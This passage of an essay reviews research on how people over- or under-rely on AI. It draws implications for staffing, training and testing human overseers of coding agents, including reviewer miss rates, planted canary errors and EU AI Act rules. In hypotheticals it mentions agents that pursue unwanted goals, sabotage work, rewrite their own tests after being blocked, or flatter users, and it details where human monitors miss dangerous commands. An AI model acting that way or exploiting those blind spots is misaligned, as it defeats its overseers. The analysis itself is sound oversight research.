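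The researchers scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1. Familiarity, which included having heard about AI in the news, made up two-fifths of the score. Experience, such as programming or using applications they recognised as AI, made up another two-fifths, and two quiz questions made up the rest. A statistical model then predicted how often people would switch after advice from an AI.

| Predicted switching to AI advice | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
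|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four curves rise and then fall, but the differences are modest. Skill at the task mattered about as much as AI background. After AI advice, participants who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Horowitz and Kahn fitted the curves only to rounds with AI advice, so we can't tell whether people with a middling AI background would have been just as ready to follow a human analyst.

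### How far the data support the fall

In the model, a person's AI background, b, changes the log odds of switching by

1.289b − 1.547b²

This expression peaks at b = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so the falling part of the curve is based on data from fewer than a quarter of them.

The last figure in the table is even less reliable. If we start from 20 per cent at b = 0, the formula gives 16 per cent only at b = 1, and nobody scored 1. Horowitz and Kahn give the highest score as 0.86 in one place and 0.90 in another, and the formula gives about 19 per cent for both. Over the range of scores people had, predicted switching therefore rises from 20 to 25 per cent and then falls to 19, so the people with the most AI background are predicted to switch about as often as those with none. The knowledge curve does end at a score that people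 achieved, but only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

The squared term in the model is statistically significant, but this shows only that the relationship is curved. If switching rose and then levelled off, the model could still produce a negative squared term, and its curve would then have to fall at some point. The raw averages are better evidence of a fall. They peaked at a background score of around 0.2, near the average, then declined and flattened out above about 0.31. Some decline therefore seems real, although the raw averages peak at about half the score at which the model's curve does. A more convincing test would fit one straight line below a turning point chosen in advance and another above it, and check that the second slopes downwards.

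The model also covers only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, because it used participants' political views and attitudes to AI, and many participants had no score for one or the other. People who answer "don't know" to questions about AI may well have little AI background, so leaving them out could affect the low end of the curve most.

Even if the hump is entirely real, it reflects differences between people, not between AI systems. The closest comparison of systems comes from how the adviser was described. Participants switched about 1.7 percentage points more often when they read that the AI had been extensively tested.

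### Switching to right and wrong answers

Horowitz and Kahn describe the low end of the curve as algorithm aversion and the peak as automation bias, but they measured only how often people switched their answers. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that researchers count switches because a person whose final answer matches the AI's might have given that answer anyway. Counting switches avoids this problem but doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

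*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition under which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. How often people switch to the AI's answer does not measure this. Suppose an AI disagrees with each of two people in 50 of 100 rounds, and is right in 25 of those 50. If one person switches every time the AI is right and never when it is wrong, and the other does the opposite, both switch in 25 per cent of rounds, but only the first relies on the AI appropriately.

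In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn compare switches from wrong answers to right ones with switches in the other direction, among people who had performed poorly during practice. About half of the switches were improvements among those with the least AI background, and nearly 70 per cent were among those with the most. This supports the idea that knowledge helps people choose when to follow advice. But the comparison leaves out cases where people ignored good advice, so someone could score well by switching only when the answer was obvious.

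### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. This time they separated right advice from wrong. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so nobody could make that mistake. For trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated by regression were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent respectively. The cadets' advantage is substantial, but it is based on only 20 errors by cadets.

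The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't reduce their algorithm aversion. They say the AI contradicted the participant's first answer in these trials, but the totals suggest that the analysis also includes trials in which it didn't. Each person completed five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice. That would give about 524 trials with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, close to the 516 and 1,592 in the analysis.

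It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who recognised a friendly aircraft, learned that the AI agreed and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The two figures near 45 per cent would then be largely cases of agreement, and we couldn't use them to compare the groups' aversion to algorithms.

Cadets may also have resisted wrong advice because they were good at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after the regression controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of a person's skill.

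AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice, but Kahn and colleagues modelled its effect as a straight line, so they could have missed a hump-shaped relationship. They suggest that the cadets are further along the earlier curve, towards accurate judgement. The cadets' average background was 0.41, almost exactly where the fitted curve peaks, so on that curve they should have switched more than the public, but they switched less. The raw averages, however, peaked near 0.2, which puts the cadets on the declining side. The two studies weighted the parts of the score differently, so the comparison is approximate, but it gives little support to the idea that a person's AI background alone determines how much they rely on AI.

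The cadets paid more attention than the public to what they read about the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. The public switched in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of cases respectively. Responding to an adviser's test record seems a useful habit in an overseer, provided the record is accurate.

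Their opinions of AI differed too. Kahn and colleagues subtracted the percentage who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed:

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| It is more accurate than humans, on balance | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets seem to see AI as dangerous but not malicious, much as they might see a rifle. Of these statements, "sinister" comes closest to attributing bad intentions. Rejecting it could protect a cadet from Marta's mistake of seeing sabotage in a broken script, but it could also lead her to overlook an agent that really was pursuing a goal. The experiment couldn't test either possibility, because its AI adviser was only a line of text with a randomly chosen recommendation and had no goal to notice or miss.

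The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had become widely known. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, since recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on technology and most people still know little about AI. Their argument is reasonable for the task but much less so for opinions about AI, which could have changed considerably in three years. The groups also differed in other ways. The public came from nine countries, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public. Military training may well explain the cadets' better judgement, but this comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

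### When people misjudge where a model will fail

General knowledge of AI may be less useful than knowing where a particular system goes wrong. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise about language models, using questions from 79 tasks. They call the way people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another the "human generalization function". Their simulation with models from 2023 and earlier suggested that a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it, at least when mistakes have serious consequences.

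An example with two models illustrates their explanation. The weaker model can only do arithmetic. The stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user tries both and correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic. After seeing the stronger one handle multivariable calculus, she assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question.

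If there are 100 questions of each kind, the weaker model answers 100 and gets them all right, while the stronger one answers 300 and gets 200 right. Suppose the user gains 1 from each right answer and loses k from each wrong one. The user then gains 100 from the weaker model and 200 − 100k from the stronger one, so the stronger model is the better choice if k is less than 1 and the worse choice if k is greater than 1.

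Real models produced similar traps. Llama-2, for example, correctly tracked one player through a series of position swaps in a football match, then failed on a nearly identical question about another player. People who had seen it answer the first question correctly became more confident that it would answer the second correctly. Wrong answers influenced people more than right ones. The researchers' model of human judgement predicted that people would change their minds 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

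GPT-4 came last at the highest stakes, but the eight models' scores were close, and they hardly reflect how many answers each model got wrong. At the 99 per cent threshold, the calculation takes a weighted average in which a wrong answer counts 99 times as heavily as a right one. The score therefore depends almost entirely on people's simulated confidence in the answers a model got wrong, which was a little over 60 per cent for every model. GPT-4's mistakes were slightly harder to anticipate than those of other models, but a user could still have encountered fewer of them in total.

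Dreyfuss and Raux proposed that people may generalise badly about AI because they expect the same tasks to be difficult for it as for people. In their laboratory experiments, ChatGPT's success on mathematics problems was unrelated to how difficult people find them, yet participants relied heavily on human difficulty to predict it. They kept making this error even after seeing many of ChatGPT's answers, and it could lead them to use the AI too much or too little. Participants overused the AI less when the researchers made it appear less human-like. This is one of the few experimental results connecting anthropomorphism to reliance, though participants projected a human pattern of ability onto the AI, not a human purpose.

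### Newer models and expert users

No comparable test of people's expectations seems to cover the models of late 2026, which still have surprising gaps. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested them on questions that people find easy, and its examples include some that several models from different companies get wrong. One of its research questions is whether the models lack the ability or have it but use it inconsistently. If they use it inconsistently, a user who has seen one right answer could easily overestimate the chance that the next will be right.

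Rarer failures are also harder to locate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this problem in economic terms, with an AI's usefulness depending on both its average quality and whether users can find the areas where it is reliable. A user will soon learn where a system fails if it fails on one kind of request in five, but if it fails on one kind in a thousand, she may not encounter the failure until it matters.

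Repeated feedback can help, at least among motivated experts. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before deciding on a final answer.

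The teams switched from a right answer to an agent's wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time. When their own answer was wrong, they failed to adopt a right one 3.9 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 per cent. When the two agents disagreed, the teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the tournament.

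The players also learned which agents were good. They knew the agents only by nickname, yet the order in which they chose them as teammates broadly matched the agents' performance (a correlation of 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, with eight agents in each tournament). Unlike the aircraft experiments, the tournaments show how people's judgements of competence varied with the systems' ability. Gor and colleagues don't report whether better agents misled their teammates more or less often.

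Middling trivia teams struck the best balance between trusting the agents too much and too little. Strong teams tended to ignore good advice, and weak teams tended to accept bad advice. This relationship is also nonlinear, but judgement was best in the middle, where Horowitz and Kahn expected it to be worst. The two results don't contradict each other, because one concerns skill at trivia and the other background in AI, and the tournaments had only nine teams. They do show that claims about "expertise" can mislead if they don't specify the subject.

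An agent that agreed with these players could still mislead them. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. An overseer who asks a second AI to check the first could be misled in the same way if both make the same mistake.

### The same mark from a colleague and from an AI

Many overseers check a judgement that someone or something else has already made, rather than choosing between answers as trivia players do. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether it matters who made the judgement. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient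 version. A checklist stated which of the student's five answers were correct, so the mistake was easy to find.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were further from the fair mark if they thought the harsh one came from an AI. The average distance was 1.58 points, compared with 1.38 when they thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, though the unadjusted averages differ by only about 14 per cent. When the mark was too lenient, labelling it as an AI's made no clear difference. That estimate was much less precise, but a combined analysis confirmed that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

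The harsh AI mark had a clear effect on teachers who considered themselves good with technology, and a small, uncertain effect on the rest. But the estimates for some groups of teachers overlap, and considering oneself good with technology isn't the same as understanding AI. Comparing only two groups also can't reveal a rise followed by a fall, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

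Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh mark stand because it made the AI seem competent and responsible. They attribute 73 per cent of the effect to perceived ability and 47 per cent to perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so they must overlap. Teachers also rated the grader after marking the work, and may have adjusted their ratings to fit the mark they had just given. On average, they rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh.

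The study's most relevant finding on agency is that teachers' opinion of a colleague depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient, while their opinion of the AI stayed much the same. Goulas and colleagues infer that people see an algorithm as a fixed set of rules. That may be a fair view of a simple marking program. But an overseer who saw a coding agent this way would treat a suspiciously generous test result as just another output of its rules, and would have little reason to ask what the agent was trying to achieve by producing it.

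## Staffing and training human oversight

A course that helps Joel could make Marta's judgement worse, so before choosing a course, an employer needs to know which error its staff tend to make and the consequences of each error.

### What the two errors cost

Overseers have to decide which odd events in an agent's logs to investigate as possible signs of a goal it shouldn't be pursuing. If they investigate and find only a mistyped path, that is a false alarm. If the agent does have such a goal and they let the event pass, that is a miss. The expected loss per week is

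L = c_F × r_F + c_M × r_M

where c_F and c_M are the costs of one false alarm and one miss, and r_F and r_M are the numbers expected in a week.

In this invented example, a false alarm wastes one hour of work and a miss wastes 50. Two teams each review 1,000 odd events a week, 20 of which reflect an unwanted goal. The table shows the hours each team loses per week with no training, after a course on ruling out ordinary causes, and after a course on spotting faults that serve a single goal.

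| Team | No course | Course on dull causes | Course on goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees too many goals | 300 false alarms, 2 misses: 400 hours | 150 false alarms, 4 misses: 350 hours | 450 false alarms, 1 miss: 500 hours |
| Sees too few goals | 20 false alarms, 14 misses: 720 hours | 10 false alarms, 17 misses: 860 hours | 60 false alarms, 7 misses: 410 hours |

Each course helps one team and harms the other. The two rows could also describe a single team at different times, if its members attributed too many goals to the chatbots they used to supervise and now attribute too few to the agents that replaced them. The course on dull causes would have saved them 50 hours a week then, but repeating it now would add 140. A team that doesn't know which way it errs should measure this before paying for either course.

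The hours lost to each kind of error also determine when an investigation is worthwhile. If p is the probability that an event reflects an unwanted goal, ignoring the event loses 50p hours on average, and investigating it wastes 1 − p hours on average. Investigating is better whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. An overseer who correctly puts the chance of sabotage at 5 per cent should therefore investigate, even though she will find an ordinary cause 19 times out of 20. Frequent false alarms don't prove over-attribution, and a manager who told her to be less suspicious because of them would make her judgement less accurate.

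### Measuring the direction of the error

Raw counts of mistakes can mislead about whether people rely on AI too much or too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT to answer quiz questions. Students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly 46 times, and followed an incorrect one to a wrong answer 13 times. The researchers took this as a sign that students did not over-rely on the AI. But in another 46 conversations, students went wrong by following advice that was correct but irrelevant, and adding these to the 13 reverses the comparison. The counts also depend on how often ChatGPT was right, because students can only ignore correct suggestions when they receive them. A fair measure divides each kind of error by the number of chances to make it.

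Human overseers should be scored separately on the threats they miss and the safe commands they block. In one browser game, players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The game's developer published statistics on 409,000 decisions in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev). About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Counting only missed threats would give top marks even to people who blocked nearly everything. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) also scores automated reviewers on both errors, by pairing each dangerous task with a matching safe one.

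A team could test its judgement of goals by having overseers predict the next action in its own agents' logs, as in the study proposed earlier. In half of the cases the agent was pursuing something it shouldn't, and in the other half the trouble had a dull cause. Suppose the next action serves the suspected goal in 10 per cent of repeated runs in the dull cases and 70 per cent in the others. Three overseers, one of them a new colleague called Ines, might score as follows:

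| Overseer | Prediction, dull cases | Error | Prediction, goal cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 50% | +0.40 | 75% | +0.05 |
| Joel | 10% | 0 | 20% | −0.50 |
| Ines | 40% | +0.30 | 40% | −0.30 |

Ines's errors average zero, but she can't tell the two kinds of case apart. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) makes a similar distinction between people who rely on AI at the wrong overall rate and people who can't tell when relying on it helps. Neither course in the earlier table would help Ines much, because each would push both of her predictions in the same direction. She would probably learn more from pairs of similar-looking cases with the correct answers.

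A short test gives a better estimate of a team's accuracy than of any one person's. An overseer who recognises the goal in 12 cases out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. Ten overseers provide 200 answers, although these all cover the same 20 cases.

Whenever the model changes, the team should run the new model from the same points in the logs, because it may act differently there, and then repeat the test. Staff may also carry over their expectations of the old model. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews an experiment in which Duan and colleagues found that people tend to transfer the trust they learned with one AI system to the next, which they rarely do between human teammates.

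### How many reviewers it takes

If each reviewer independently catches a share p of dangerous actions, n reviewers catch

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the dangerous-command study of Claude Code, human reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If reviewers at that rate missed commands independently of one another, two would catch 25 per cent, five would catch 52 per cent and ten would catch 77 per cent. Sixteen would be needed to exceed the 89 per cent caught by the automated check alone.

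The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on session length. Testers caught 17 per cent early in a session but only 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Matching the automated check would take twelve reviewers at the early rate and 44 at the later one. Two reviewers early in a session would catch about as much as seven after 50 or more prompts. If fatigue explains most of the decline, an employer would gain more from shortening sessions than from hiring.

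The formula is also too optimistic, because reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose that one dangerous command in five looks alarming, that each reviewer catches 68 per cent of those, and that nobody catches any of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 13.6 per cent of all dangerous commands. But two together catch 18 per cent, instead of the 25 per cent the formula gives, and no number of reviewers can catch more than 20 per cent.

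In the browser game, for example, players missed about a third of threats on average, so two players with independent mistakes would both miss about one threat in nine. But players approved one command, "npm run analyze", 65 per cent of the time, so two players would both miss it about 42 per cent of the time. The command ran a script that sent data to an outside server, and the script's text was visible in the log just above the prompt. Only 12 per cent of players missed obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete everything on the disk.

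People and automated checks can share blind spots too. In Anthropic's figures, testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the automated check blocked but only 5 per cent of those it let through, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Adding one human reviewer to the automated check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, rather than to the 90.5 per cent expected if the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the check's.

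An extra reviewer is most useful if she works differently from the others. An employer could show one reviewer only the agent's command and another the whole session, including which files the agent had changed, and keep each from seeing the other's verdict. Hiring people with different training might also help. Having sixteen people with the same background check the same command probably would not help, and telling each of them about the other fifteen could make them less careful.

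### Rotation, planted tests and automated checks

Mitchell and colleagues propose several measures to address fatigue, including compulsory breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Regular work without AI also preserves the skill an overseer needs to judge the agent's work. Rotation can relieve a tired reviewer, but it can't correct a habit that the whole team shares.

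They also suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and treating missed ones as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining. Planted errors matter most when real danger is rare. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer sees 200 a day, she sees a dangerous one about every 50 working days. Planting two a day would show her 100 for every real one, and after a month her employer would have a rough estimate of how many she catches.

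Such a programme is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could misuse the results in performance reviews. Staff would then have a reason to learn what planted commands look like instead of reading all commands carefully. If every planted command were dangerous, staff could also score well by rejecting anything unusual. The team should therefore include harmless commands that look suspicious, such as the routine command for clearing old build files that players of the browser game blocked 45 per cent of the time.

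Automated review can take over checking individual commands, though Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that it missed 11 per cent of the dangerous ones in Anthropic's test. Instead of rereading every command, overseers could examine what a whole series of actions achieves. No study in this area seems to show that people do this well, but it would at least not duplicate the automated check.

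Employers also have to choose whom to assign to oversight. Across the studies in Romeo and Conti's review, professional experience was the most consistent protection against following wrong AI advice. But in three conditions of *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors were more likely than members of the public to give a wrong answer when the AI's suggestion was right. Experts may therefore be a poor choice for a team that already rejects too much AI advice, even though they may help one that accepts too much.

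According to Mitchell and colleagues, the overseer should preferably not benefit from approving the work. Developers who supervise their own coding agents nearly always benefit, because each refusal delays their project.

### Making people judge for themselves

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept a machine's answer, for instance by having them give their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such features with 199 people choosing substitute ingredients for meals. According to Romeo and Conti, people who used these features followed wrong recommendations significantly less often than people who saw only simple explanations. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. Participants liked and trusted the forcing functions less than the explanations, so an employer who chooses tools by staff satisfaction would probably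 pick the less effective ones.

People who answer before seeing an AI's advice can cling to their answer. In an experiment with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, Cabitza and colleagues compared doctors who saw the AI's reading first with doctors who made their own reading first. Those who saw the AI's reading first were more accurate overall but were swayed more by wrong advice. Those who made their own reading first sometimes stuck to it when the AI disagreed, and sometimes trusted the AI's later advice too much after it had agreed with them.

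Bo and colleagues measured both errors in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer they saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and could answer again. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a warning to check it, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or without the answer stated directly, so they had to work it out themselves.

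The three remedies generally reduced over-reliance, but they did so by reducing reliance overall, including on good advice. Only the warning improved people's ability to rely on the model at the right times, and only on the logic questions. Leaving out the answer made people better at sticking to their own judgement when they should, but they took much longer. Participants also tended to gain more confidence when they had decided wrongly whether to rely on the advice. Bo and colleagues recommend deciding which error matters more for each task, which the loss formula represents by how heavily it weights each error.

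*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) shows the same difficulty in telling good advice from bad. Its 108 participants planned meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. They abandoned 46 per cent of their correct answers when the suggestion was wrong (94 of 203), and corrected a similar share of their wrong answers, 42 per cent, when it was right (200 of 481).

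Participants then saw the same suggestion with one of six kinds of support. Showing the AI's confidence level improved their accuracy. Questions that prompted reflection did not significantly improve it. The researchers suspect that the extra effort and scrutiny lowered both performance and trust. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

Forcing functions can also produce new mistakes in writing tasks. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 people each complete eight tasks in which they wrote answers for a customer-support chatbot with an AI's help. The forcing functions improved overall text quality but did not significantly reduce the damage done by the AI's fabrications. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text, even when the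 two contradicted each other. An overseer could similarly record her suspicion about an agent and paste the agent's innocent explanation underneath, without deciding between them.

All these experiments concern advice, and none involved an AI with a goal for participants to discover. For an agent, the closest equivalent would be to have the overseer write down what she expects it to do next before she reads its explanation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording such judgements in advance because this prevents the agent's view from influencing the overseer's and leaves a record for later audits. If the overseer also gives a probability, the record can be used to measure her signed error over time, with almost no extra work.

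### Showing people failures and limits

Many training courses begin with examples of AI going wrong. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which Nourani and colleagues varied whether 116 participants saw a system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do. The system's explanations made participants more confident without correcting either first impression.

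A training course that opens with a dramatic case of sabotage might lead overseers to see sabotage where there is none, while one that opens with many harmless glitches might lead them to miss real sabotage. To guard against both errors, trainers can mix the two kinds of case from the start, vary the order between trainees, and test whether the order affects their judgement.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, examined the effect of disclosing a system's limits. A representative sample of 418 people in the United Kingdom judged an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Beforehand, some received no examples, others saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and one group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the prediction. Only this last disclosure reliably affected how closely people's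 trust in individual predictions tracked the AI's performance. The set of images a person saw explained much more of the variation than anything they had read.

Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they had little help because the researchers did not tell them the correct diagnoses. They also struggled to distinguish their trust in a prediction from how accurate they thought it was. This is another reason to ask overseers to predict an agent's behaviour instead of rating their trust.

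Telling people that a system makes mistakes can lead them to check its output more carefully. In an experiment with 93 people selecting job candidates, Kupfer and colleagues found that those who had learned about possible errors examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, and that people who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions. Emphasising participants' responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but Romeo and Conti note that an earlier review had also judged accountability ineffective on its own. Requiring overseers to sign for each approval may therefore establish whom to blame for a mistake without making them much more attentive.

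### Teaching people about AI

Courses in AI literacy have had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied people who worked with a chatbot on a ranking problem. The chatbot tended to adopt its users' mistakes, which worsened both its advice and their final answers. Teaching people about AI and how to prompt it made the chatbot less likely to repeat their wrong rankings, but their errors still affected its advice. Overseers who ask an agent leading questions about its behaviour could have the same problem. For example, if an overseer suggests that a change in behaviour was a glitch, the agent may simply agree.

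*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a literacy course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. An earlier preprint by Aru et al. (2025) found that a short course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Both results may be right, since a student can learn to ask better questions and still accept a wrong answer.

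Knowing about the dangers of agents does not seem to be enough to make people oversee them more carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 73 per cent knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. These developers did not report approving agents' actions more carefully than the others did. Even among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. These are self-reports from a single survey. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts, which could hide a real benefit of awareness.

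General lessons may also be too far removed from the system an overseer supervises. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest giving users plain reports on how a particular model tends to behave, to correct what users infer about it from a few answers. A report on an agent could give figures for how often the agent tries another route after someone blocks the first, and how often the new route involves changing its own tests. Joel could compare these figures with his predictions.

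It is uncertain how well any of this would carry over to the workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the existing research as either largely conceptual or reliant on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. It adds that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. An employer that tries one of these remedies should therefore test its own staff before and afterwards, counting both errors.

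### How organisations create opposite errors

An organisation's rules can push its staff towards trusting automation too much or too little. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the US Army's management of its Patriot missile system with the US Navy's management of its AEGIS combat system. They describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system, and people followed incorrect directions from the Patriot's automation. The Navy's approach, which they describe as biased towards the human, had the opposite problem, and a bias against the automation caused harm. A warning against over-reliance would therefore have suited only the Army.

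Airbus and Boeing follow different design philosophies about how pilots and automation should interact. In their comparison of the two, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita find that each philosophy carries its own risks, even with highly trained pilots. They recommend keeping a design philosophy consistent, especially in systems likely to be upgraded, and explaining any departure from it to existing users.

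In the third case, Tesla tried to correct drivers' behaviour by changing its software. US regulators had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them an update with more prominent alerts and extra checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Drivers could skip the written summary that came with the update, and they received no training or test. Regulators opened a new investigation in April 2024. According to the report, it is not yet clear how well the changes worked.

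The report also cites research in which drivers carried over their trust in a more capable automated system to others that may have been less capable, much as people did in Duan and colleagues' experiment. It recommends that organisations review their policies regularly and update them as the technology changes.

These case studies can't show how much each factor contributed, because the organisations differed in many ways and the researchers chose cases with known accidents. They also concern people's reliance on systems, not the goals people attribute to those systems.

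### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for remote biometric identification. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their capacities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Providers must also let overseers stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

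None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it includes Article 14, which is in section 2.

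For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. If each person independently spots 60 per cent of false matches, two spot 84 per cent. But if each also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true matches, the pair rejects 19 per cent. Separate checks matter because a second person who has seen the first one's verdict is less likely to catch a mistake in it.

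The duty on automation bias requires awareness, and the survey of developers gives little reason to expect awareness alone to change what people approve. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also objects that the duty is difficult to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an employer that gives its overseers forty approvals an hour creates such a context, even if the provider's manual warns about the bias.

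Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance or a system's goals. The duties to detect anomalies and unexpected performance and to interpret output correctly could both cover an agent that pursues something its developers didn't intend. But a person can detect an anomaly and still misjudge its purpose. If the Act applied to Joel's coding agent, he could meet these requirements and still make his usual mistake, because the Act wouldn't require him to ask why the agent changed the test.
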